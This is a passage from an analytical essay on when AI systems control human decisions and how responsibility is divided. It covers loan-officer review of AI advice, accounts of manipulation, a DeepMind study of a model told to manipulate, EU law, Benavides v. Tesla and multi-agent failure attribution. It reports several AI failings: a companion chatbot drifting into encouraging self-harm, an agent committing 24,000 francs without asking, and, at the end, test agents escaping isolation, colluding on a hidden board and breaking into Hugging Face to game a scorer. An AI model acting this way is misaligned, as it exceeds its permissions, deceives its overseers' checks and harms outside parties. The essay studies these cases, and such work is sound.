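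The allegations in *Raine*, if true, would show that the chatbot made suicide easier and made help seem less available. That could be enough to make the company liable, particularly if it had a duty to protect vulnerable users, even if the chatbot could neither ensure nor prevent the user's death. We therefore can't infer from either suit that chatbots control their users.

### The officer's refusal and the credit score

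In OQ's dispute with SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right. The ruling applies if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

A strict application of Hart and Honoré's rule would probably have favoured SCHUFA. Nobody forced the bank to refuse, and its staff knew they were refusing a loan because of an agency's score. They didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, but after *Field* an adult's choice can be informed even if something important about the supplier is hidden. Feinberg's account fits the judgment better. Banks refused in almost all cases after a poor score, so the refusal was about as predictable as a human response can be.

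The judgment also fits his view that an act can belong to more than one party. The judges could treat the score as a decision without denying that the bank had decided too. This is a sensible result for a right to an explanation, since OQ needed information from both the scoring company and the bank. It would be less satisfactory in a criminal trial, where the question is whether to punish a particular person.

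The officer who accepts every recommendation raises the same conflict in Feinberg's account as Kennedy's customer. Her refusal is entirely expectable, but one word on a screen is enough to obtain it, which suggests that her own habits explain it. Du Bois-Pedain's point about exploitation helps decide between these considerations. If the bank gives the officer 300 files a day because it knows she will approve whatever the AI suggests, it can't treat her lack of resistance as evidence that the decisions are hers. If she has plenty of time but prefers not to read the files, more of the responsibility is hers.

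### What a review must contain

A human review interrupts the AI's control only if the reviewer makes a choice of her own. Hart and Honoré's criteria, that an act be free, deliberate and informed, are a useful guide to what counts as such a choice, though they don't explain all the criminal cases.

A reviewer is free only if she has the authority to reject a recommendation and can use it without being punished. An officer who loses her bonus whenever she disagrees with the AI has formal authority but isn't free to use it. Requiring reviewers to write a long justification when they disagree, but none when they agree, limits their freedom in a similar way, though less severely.

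A loan officer's review is deliberate only if she considers the particular application. The time she has for each one is a rough check on whether she can. An officer with 300 files and an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, including opening the file and recording the result. She might spot an obvious mistake in that time, but she can't form her own view of a complicated business loan.

To be informed, the reviewer needs some facts that don't come from the AI, and some understanding of how it reaches its recommendations and where it tends to go wrong. If the AI summarises an applicant's bank statements and leaves out a regular source of income, an officer who reads only the summary will repeat the mistake however carefully she thinks. Guidelines from European data protection regulators in 2018 similarly require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and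 who considers all the relevant data.

These conditions make a real choice possible, but an officer can meet all of them and still defer to the AI out of habit. Colorado's legislators therefore also required that the reviewer not default to the system's output. A bank might try to prove that its officers meet this requirement by reporting how often they disagree with the AI, but that figure can be misleading. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

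| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | 18 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 23 |
| Officer who rejects 23 at random | 0 or 1 of 20, on average | 22 or 23 of 980, on average | 23 |

Both officers disagree with 2.3 percent of the recommendations, but only the careful one reviews them. If the AI became more accurate, she would disagree even less often, and her record would look more like that of someone who accepts everything.

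A better test is to mix some deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and see how many the officer catches. The bank should record the correct answers so that no applicant suffers. Some of the errors should be ones she can find only by opening the original documents. If she rejects most of the wrong recommendations and few of the correct ones, her choice depends on the applicant's circumstances. If she catches almost none, the AI is making the bank's decisions, even though a person approves them.

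## Persuasion and manipulation of the person who decides

A loan officer can have the authority, time and documents to review an AI adviser's recommendation and still decide exactly as the adviser's designers hoped. The adviser may have convinced her with reasons, or frightened her with stories about officers who lost their jobs after approving a bad loan. Most people would say that the adviser manipulated her in the second case, and some would add that it controlled her decision. These are separate claims, because manipulation concerns how a system influences somebody and control concerns how much the outcome depends on the system. An honest adviser that every officer believes may control more loans than a manipulative one that nobody trusts.

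Manipulation still bears on control, because it might take the choice away from the officer while leaving her signature on the form.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Carroll and colleagues explain that this account is appealing because people can't consent to an influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. But people sometimes notice manipulation and give in anyway. For example, a website may let customers subscribe with one click and then make cancelling so tedious that they keep paying. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) includes this design among the problematic influences a definition should cover, even though customers can see what is happening.

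Telling people that a system is an AI may not protect them either. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how deeply people became emotionally involved with a program that repeated parts of their questions back to them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can even deepen users' trust in it.

A second account treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses a version of it in which a manipulator deliberately gets around or weakens the target's capacity to reason, whereas a rational persuader offers evidence for the target to examine. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs are a difficult case for this account. They give most smokers no new information and work by disgust, yet they don't clearly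 manipulate anyone. The account also doesn't easily cover selective truth. An adviser that reports every fact against an applicant and none in her favour leaves the officer able to reason, but only from one-sided evidence.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as purposeful influence in which the aim of showing people their reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. YouTube's "watch next" feature fits this definition because it selects whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch it. The account suits software because it requires a function, not an intention. But it also covers a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections. If the voters check those arguments and find them good, it is odd to say that she has taken over their choice. Similarly, an adviser rewarded whenever officers agree with it might learn to provide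 accurate files only because they win the most agreement, and the account would cover that adviser too. Klenk himself regards avoiding classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative as a key challenge.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation, but they identify four components: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The first three suggest a plausible account: a system manipulates people if it behaves as though it is covertly pursuing an incentive to change them. But this account seems to include one of their own examples, software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software earns its reward by changing what pupils believe, and few pupils know how it works, yet its purpose is to teach them. The account can also miss real cases. A chatbot might copy emotional blackmail from novels in its training data without gaining anything from the user's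 response. It would then have no instrumental control incentive, but the user would feel the same pressure.

These accounts mainly describe how an attempt at manipulation works. They set no threshold for how reliably it has to succeed, so a clumsy guilt trip that influences almost nobody can still be manipulation.

### A study with 10,101 participants

Akbulut and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, measured the attempt and its success separately. In March 2026 they reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, with participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements and gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups:

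- The first group read information cards that favoured one side.
- The second talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one side, and instructions not to deceive or invent facts.
- The third did the same, but with a model that had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Afterwards everyone gave a final view and faced a choice that seemed to involve real money, such as giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

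The researchers use "propensity" to mean how often the model's replies contain manipulative cues. They looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. A second language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its accuracy. It found cues in 30.3 percent of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when the first model had only the hidden goal. These counts are rough because the second model was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones.

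"Efficacy" is how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with those of the card readers. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the model promoted.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

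On policy, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate, but this made no statistically significant difference to how many people switched sides. Some cues may backfire, since appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to undermine trust in other sources were associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may have tried guilt on the people who were hardest to persuade. On health, the instructions did make a difference, and without them the model did no better than the cards.

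The health result is partly due to the baseline, because the health cards, which presented reviews from supposed focus groups, were more persuasive than the cards on the other two topics. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive when it discussed health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

Behaviour changed less than belief. About 60 percent of people who had discussed investments with the model staked a bonus on the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52 percent of those who had read cards. More people signed policy petitions after talking to the model, but the increase in donations was not significant. Neither measure of behaviour changed significantly for health.

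Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while participants in the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. For example, participants in India were less likely to strengthen a view they already held about policy or health, but more likely to commit money. These comparisons pool the card readers with everyone who talked to the model, so they show that the populations behaved differently, but not that the model influenced one more than another.

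### Average effects and individual choices

Among people who opposed the promoted fund, 62 of every 100 switched after talking to the model with the hidden goal, compared with 35 of every 100 who read the cards. Suppose the conversation put off nobody whom the cards would have persuaded, which is the same assumption the loan example made about advice. Then 27 of those 62 people, or about 44 percent, would not have switched if they had read the cards instead. If the conversation did put some people off, the share could be anywhere from 44 to 100 percent. The study can't narrow that range, because nobody both read the cards and had the conversation.

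A small average difference can hide large effects on individuals. On health, 41 in 100 people switched after talking to the model with the hidden goal, and 46 in 100 switched after reading the cards. The totals would be the same if all 41 would also have switched after reading the cards, or if all 41 switched only because of the conversation and a different 46 would have switched only because of the cards.

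A person who switched only because of the conversation was not necessarily under the model's control. The conversation was a but-for cause of her switch, as a good newspaper article might have been. To have two-way power over her, the model would also have needed to be able to keep her on her original side. The researchers assigned the promoted side at random, so their data could show how far the model moves a group in each direction. The data can't show this for one person, because she has only one first conversation about a fund. The group results are evidence against near-complete control, since 38 percent of the people who began on the side the model was not promoting in the investment question stayed there.

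The efficacy figures also count every change of mind, whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who discussed the funds may have engaged more deeply with the technical details than people who read cards. If so, some of the largest effects in the study came from learning.

### How people judge someone who was manipulated

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested when manipulation reduces the responsibility of the person who acts. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using stories in which an event leads a person to cause a death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table, killing a man. In the comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into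 the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded.

Murray and Lombrozo asked participants to rate each character's causal role, free will, blame and moral responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7, then averaged the answers. A person who killed intentionally scored 3.52 after full manipulation and 5.74 after an accident like the one involving the pigeon. The later experiments added the features of manipulation one at a time. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was human, acted intentionally, or foresaw what the second person would do. Three other features lowered the second person's rating. The table gives the averages for second persons who intended the death.

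| What the first person did | Without this feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypassed the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect, and only bypassing took the rating below the midpoint of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo attribute this to robustness. A drug that implants a desire makes the death depend less on the businessman's own wishes and more on the tourist's.

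The comparison in the last row helps separate manipulation from control. In both versions the first person foresees and intends every step, and the plan works. In one he bypasses the second person's reasoning with a drug or a subliminal signal, and in the other he changes the second person's surroundings, knowing how that person will reason. Participants held the second person far more responsible when his own reasoning had produced the act. In that version they rated the first person's responsibility at 5.90 and the second's at 5.42, so they didn't treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. This fits Feinberg's view that an act can belong to two people.

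The stories are very different from a conversation with a chatbot. An AI adviser that argues with an officer is more like the person who changes the surroundings than the one who uses the drug. These results therefore suggest that people would still hold the officer largely responsible, even if the adviser predicted her every thought. A court might reasonably disagree if the adviser had invented the facts she was reasoning about.

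### Undue influence

Courts can set aside a will, a gift or a contract for undue influence, which requires them to decide whether a choice that looks voluntary was really somebody else's. For wills, English judges ask whether someone overrode the free choice of the person who made it. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge told the jury that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Others may lawfully persuade her, including by appealing to affection or gratitude, but they may not pressure her into giving in without convincing her.

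This is close to a test of control, and it is met only if the attempt succeeds. Someone who nags a dying aunt for her house has not overborne her will if she always meant to leave it to him. The test concerns one person on one occasion, so a judge considers how frail she was, who had access to her and what she said to others. Evidence that similar pressure works on 62 percent of people would help the judge very little.

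The rules for gifts between living people are less demanding. If the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient, and the gift is too large to explain by ordinary motives, a court presumes undue influence unless the recipient shows that the giver decided freely. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, whose rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice, and given it her property. The judges found no sign that anybody had pressed her to give, but most held that she could have recovered what remained of the money if she had not waited so long to ask for it.

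For wills, the law requires something like control, while for gifts a relationship of trust can be enough to shift the burden of proof. The rule for gifts is the better model for a chatbot that people confide in, because the company has the records and the user usually does not. It also gives the company a practical way to rebut the presumption of undue influence, by making sure users get independent advice before a large decision.

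### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, material distortion means a substantial effect that undermines free choice, not a minor influence, and lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.

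The words "would not have otherwise taken" amount to a but-for test, which is a much lower standard than control. Suppose an adviser invents debts, and most officers notice but one in twenty refuses a loan because of it. The adviser controls very few decisions, but it could still breach the article, which also covers harm to people other than the person deceived. An honest adviser whose recommendations the officer always accepts has complete control in practice but does not breach the article. The other conditions concern how the system works and how much damage it does, so the article mainly bans a kind of conduct.

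Evidence of average effects is more useful to a regulator than in a dispute over a will. A regulator who wants to keep a system off the market can rely on evidence that it distorts some people's decisions, without identifying those people, but an individual who seeks compensation has to show that it distorted her own decision.

Krook argues that the Act will miss harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months of conversations that each seem insignificant, without noticeably distorting any single decision. One of Krook's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who wanted to kill the Queen. A chatbot reassured him that this did not make him mad and that he would succeed. If he would have gone ahead without the reassurance, the chatbot did not change his decision, although it may have removed a chance for him to reconsider. The chatbot lawsuits over suicides raise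 the same difficulty. Krook is convincing that such harm is hard to prove, but the text of the Act's article doesn't exclude gradual effects, and conversation logs could provide evidence that a person's plans were hardening.

### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give safe motivations to future AI systems that resemble the human brain, doubts that anyone can draw the line these laws rely on. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people's goals are underdetermined and easy to change. Both good counsel and brainwashing change them, and he finds no principled way to separate the two.

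He thinks people ordinarily do it by tracing an act back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we say that Bob's will was the real source of the act. But this treats a will as if nothing caused it. The better a system can predict how people's desires respond to what they hear, the less sense it makes to ask whether a desire came from the person or from outside. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI could therefore shift human values step by step while classifying everything it said as helpful advice.

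Byrnes considers several fixes. One is to penalise an AI for changing what people want, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. He objects that plain facts also change what people want. Another is to build an AI that doesn't care what people conclude. Such an AI would be a bad teacher, because explaining something difficult requires noticing where the listener is confused and trying to clear up the confusion.

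Max Harms, who had suggested the penalty as a stopgap, replied that it should apply only to changes in what people value for its own sake. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes her plans but not her values, whereas telling her harrowing stories about pigs may change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he still doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The distinction is enough for the loan officer, because the bank has already decided that she should lend to people who will repay. Nobody has to settle what she ultimately wants from life to tell whether an adviser has misled her about an applicant.

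The strongest reply to Byrnes is a test another commenter proposed, which works even when goals are vague. The test is whether the outcome depends on the person the AI is talking to. An AI whose goal is for everyone to choose pink ponies will tailor its arguments to each listener so that they all choose pink ponies, and an observer can predict this without knowing anything about the listeners. To predict the result of honest advice, the observer would need to know what each person is like. A tester could check investment advice this way by sending in cautious and adventurous clients and seeing whether they leave with different portfolios. By this standard, the conversations in the DeepMind study were attempts at manipulation even without any cues, because the researchers picked the side at random before the model had any information about the participant.

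The tester should vary the facts as well as the people, because honest advice can also lead everybody to the same choice. If a bridge is closed, for example, honest advisers will tell everybody, and everybody will take another road. If the advice stays the same after the bridge reopens, it was not based on whether the bridge was open.

A system could still pass the test by letting people choose freely between two options that both suit it. It could also pass after spending years shaping the values that the tester takes as given. Byrnes is most worried about this gradual shift, and the reply doesn't remove that worry unless someone recorded what people valued before the AI began talking to them.

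## Dividing one outcome among developers, users and several AI systems

The loan adviser example has so far involved only one officer, but in a real bank more people and programs contribute to each refusal. A developer trains the model, the bank decides which facts it receives, several AI agents may each handle part of the file, and the officer enters the decision. All of them may be causes of the refusal, but that doesn't mean any of them controls it.

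Control can be shared, as it was among the three robbers who needed one another's skills. People can also divide control by subject, as when a bank decides how many loans to make and its software decides who gets them. It is less clear whether an outcome can have many contributors and no controller. Courts seldom have to answer that question, because they usually ask who was at fault and to what degree.

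### A crash with two causes

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the facts. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. It ran through the intersection and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

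Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the only substantial cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes and none of them has to be the main one. There was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Tesla also let them use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the owner's manual said it was for highways.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Marquette University Law School, the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share, so the $42 million is a third of a total loss of about $129 million.

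Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after business groups filed a brief in July.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the Model S should have blocked Autopilot on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that these features weren't standard, and that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane might also brake for nonexistent ones and cause a collision behind it.

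Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Compared with an ordinary 2019 car, the Model S lacked nothing that drivers expected. But if the plaintiffs' experts were right about complacency, an ordinary car would not have tempted McGee to stop watching the road. The experts admitted that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The jurors only had to decide whether a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. The evidence was probably enough for that, but it leaves real doubt about what would have happened without Autopilot.

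### Why a third of the fault is not a third of the control

McGee had far more than two-thirds of the power to prevent the crash in its final moments, because he only had to look up and brake. He had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph. He said that nothing had prevented him from acting.

Tesla had a different kind of power, which it could use only in advance. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla had the records but didn't significantly restrict his use. A longer lockout would have made the crash less likely, but Bloom acknowledged that no design change could have guaranteed that McGee would leave his phone alone.

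Shares of fault have to add up to 100 percent, but degrees of responsibility and of power over an outcome don't. A driver and an emergency braking system can each have the power to prevent a crash, and installing the system doesn't reduce the driver's power.

A party's share also depends on how badly everyone else behaved. Suppose McGee had missed the stop sign because of a heart attack that nobody could have predicted. If the jury still found that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the crash, it might put all the fault on Tesla. That would triple Tesla's share, although neither the car nor Tesla's power over it would have changed.

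Punitive damages depend even less on control. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That is a weak reason for setting it aside, because a company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than the driver. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible, is more relevant.

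### Autonomy as an excuse

Tesla could blame a driver, but a company whose AI acts without a human operator might be tempted to blame the AI. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

In Hart and Honoré's terms, the law prevents an AI from being the free agent whose choice relieves everyone before it of responsibility, but it doesn't determine who is responsible instead. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If an AI adviser invents a debt and an applicant loses a loan, the adviser's developer can't defend itself by saying that the adviser did it alone. But the developer can argue that the loan officer would have refused anyway, or that the bank had switched off a feature that checks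 debts against official records.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with a different obstacle, which is that an injured person may be unable to show how a complex product went wrong. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Two of its rules concern causation:

- If the claimant has shown that a product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
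- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Suppose a hospital's AI calculates a dose that is ten times too high and the patient's heart stops. If the court finds the software defective and such an overdose typically stops the heart, the patient doesn't have to prove that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer could still escape liability by showing that a nurse ignored the figure and gave the usual dose.

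These rules presume contribution and not control. They also don't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim merely because a third party contributed to the damage. On facts like those in *Benavides*, the victims could therefore claim their whole compensation from the carmaker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. One crash can leave a company with a third of the bill in Florida and all of it in Europe, with no difference in what the company could have done. (The directive wouldn't help OQ with her refused loan, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.)

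### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao proposes a more detailed way to divide responsibility between users and developers. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained acting together in terms of plans that fit into one another. Yao claims only that AI systems behave enough like partners for people to rely on them, not that they really share plans with people. A court would ask where the interaction departed from the plan that the person had authorised, and the main evidence would be a log of prompts, actions and approvals.

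In **tool use**, a person directs each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products applies.

In **collaborative planning**, a person and an AI divide the work. Sometimes the person sets the goal and the AI chooses how to reach it. Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In other cases the AI recommends and the person acts, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

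In **autonomous drift**, the AI replaces the goal with one that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually moves from conversation to encouraging self-harm.

For the Davos agent, Yao borrows the right-to-control test, which courts use to separate employees from independent contractors. An employer who has the right to direct how the work is done is liable for wrongs an employee commits in doing it, while a customer who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The man chose the result, and the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer. So Yao would generally hold the developer, or whoever deployed the agent, liable for letting it make expensive promises without asking. The man would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

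The test is useful because it divides control by subject. The man controlled whether anyone sought a place at Davos, but not the decision to become a sponsor. The test also depends on a right that may go unused. A bank that is entitled to tell its adviser how to weigh debts keeps that right even if it never uses it, much as the officer who accepts every recommendation keeps her authority to refuse.

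The borrowed test explains only half of the result. When a customer escapes liability for a contractor's methods, the contractor is still liable because it chose them. An AI can't pay damages, so Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, although the developer didn't choose the methods either and probably knew nothing about Davos. Making the developer pay is justified because it could have required confirmation before any large payment. That is a good reason, but it concerns the power to prevent a kind of harm, and a court could apply it under the law of defective design without mentioning contractors.

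Autonomous drift has the same difficulty. Yao compares it to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for purposes of his own. The employer stops being liable, but the employee remains liable for what he does. With an AI, Yao again holds the developer responsible, arguing that the design lacked a way to check that the conversation was still serving the user's goals.

It matters here whether the AI used an unauthorised method or adopted a new goal, and Yao offers a practical test. A court would look in the log for a goal that a person set and a chain of steps connecting it to the harmful act. If the chain exists, the AI chose a bad method for that goal, and if it doesn't, the AI drifted to a new one. The court would also check whether the act was within the AI's permissions, and whether the AI should have asked for confirmation because the act was irreversible or affected outsiders.

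The loan adviser is like the lawyers' chatbot because it recommends and the officer acts. Under Yao's approach, the officer has a duty to question a suspicious recommendation, and the developer has a duty to give her the information she needs to do so, such as sources and levels of confidence. The developer bears more of the fault if the screen shows an invented debt as though it came from a credit register, and the officer bears more if the screen marks the debt as unverified and she ignores the warning.

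Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against decided cases. The companies most likely to face liability also keep the logs. Yao proposes that courts count missing or selective records against whoever controlled them, which is sensible because it gives companies a reason to keep good records.

### The decisive error

Logs are harder to interpret when several AI agents work together. To identify which action caused a task to fail, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, ask whether the task would have succeeded if one agent's action at one step had been replaced with a correct one. If so, they call that action a decisive error. If there are several, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

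This rule applies the but-for test with a correct action as the baseline. Suppose that one agent reads an applicant's income as $30,000 instead of $80,000, a second is supposed to check the figure and doesn't, and a third recommends refusal. A correct reading by the first agent would have prevented the refusal, and so would a proper check by the second. The rule assigns blame to the first agent because it acted earlier. That may help an engineer find where the process first went wrong, but it doesn't show that the first agent had more power over the result. The second agent, whose only job was to catch mistakes, had a later chance to prevent the refusal.

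The definition identifies nobody when two mistakes are each enough to cause a refusal. The but-for test has the same problem in cases like *Kingston*, where either of two fires alone was enough to destroy the property.

Even when a decisive error exists, it is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and step. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by asking a language model to propose a correction and predict whether it would have rescued the task. It found the right step in 47.5 percent of logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 16.7 percent for the method it was tested against, and in 29.3 percent of logs from systems that people had designed, compared with 12.1 percent.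 Models have become much stronger since then, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. Better models won't remove the difficulty with redundant mistakes, though, because those cases have no decisive error to find.

### Outcomes that no single member could have prevented

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "responsibility gap" for a case in which a bad outcome occurs and no agent is responsible for it. Other writers use the term for harms caused by an AI that is not itself a moral agent. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, so there is a gap when the outcome occurs and nobody had such a strategy.

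They illustrate this with factories on a river, where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. If factories A and B each have 10 kilograms and both dump it, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not dumping. If they each have 20 kilograms and decide at the same time, neither can be sure of saving the fish, so neither is responsible.

Making them decide in turn narrows the gap. Here A decides first, and B knows what A has done.

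| Factory A | Factory B | Fish | Who could have guaranteed their survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody |
| Dumps | Holds back | Die | Nobody |
| Holds back | Dumps | Die | B |
| Holds back | Holds back | Live | |

The second row shows how strict the definition is. A alone poisoned the river, and the fish would have lived if it hadn't. Yet under the definition A isn't responsible, because when it made its choice it could not rule out that B would dump too. Any court would hold A liable. Requiring a guarantee is reasonable for control but too strict for responsibility.

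Jiang and Naumov argue that A is responsible for the gap itself, and they call this second-order responsibility. If A had held back, the outcome would have been up to B, and someone would have been responsible for any deaths. With a third factory, there can also be a gap in second-order responsibility, which third-order responsibility fills. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

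The second order is useful to anyone who builds a system of AI agents. Suppose the bank with two parallel fraud checks automates both and gives nobody the authority to override them. When both wrongly flag an applicant, neither check alone could have saved her loan. The bank could have appointed someone with the authority to save it, so the bank is responsible for the lack of such a person. This is a more precise reason to blame the bank than that it is the only party with money.

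Higher orders quickly become impractical. It would be hard to explain to a jury that someone is responsible for nobody being responsible for nobody being responsible. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether a given order is enough to close every gap is computationally very hard, and that the problem moves into a higher class of difficulty with each order.

The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome together. If all three factories have 20 kilograms and only B and C dump theirs, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then each blame the other. But a regulator can still use the group to see who would have had to cooperate, and may need to know this to prevent the next disaster.

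### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the episode from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether an AI can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

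Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. No person told them to do it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part, some perhaps only briefly. An agent could refuse, but with that many participants, one refusal would rarely have changed the outcome. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate at all, and the attack went ahead without it.

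Some agents mattered more than others. One found working credentials and later a way to make the servers reveal data. Another gained deeper access and became a coordinator. An agent that set up the message board was arguably a cause of everything that followed. But these contributions may have been replaceable too. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and might have used it more if the main one hadn't existed.

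The best candidate for a controller is PHASEONE[big], an agent that organised much of the earlier work on cheating. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. The agents it instructed passed tasks on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. This is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200. But its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July, the day the attack accelerated under other coordinators. The leaders seem to have been as replaceable as their subordinates, which was Judge Morrison's worry about the International Criminal Court's theory of control.

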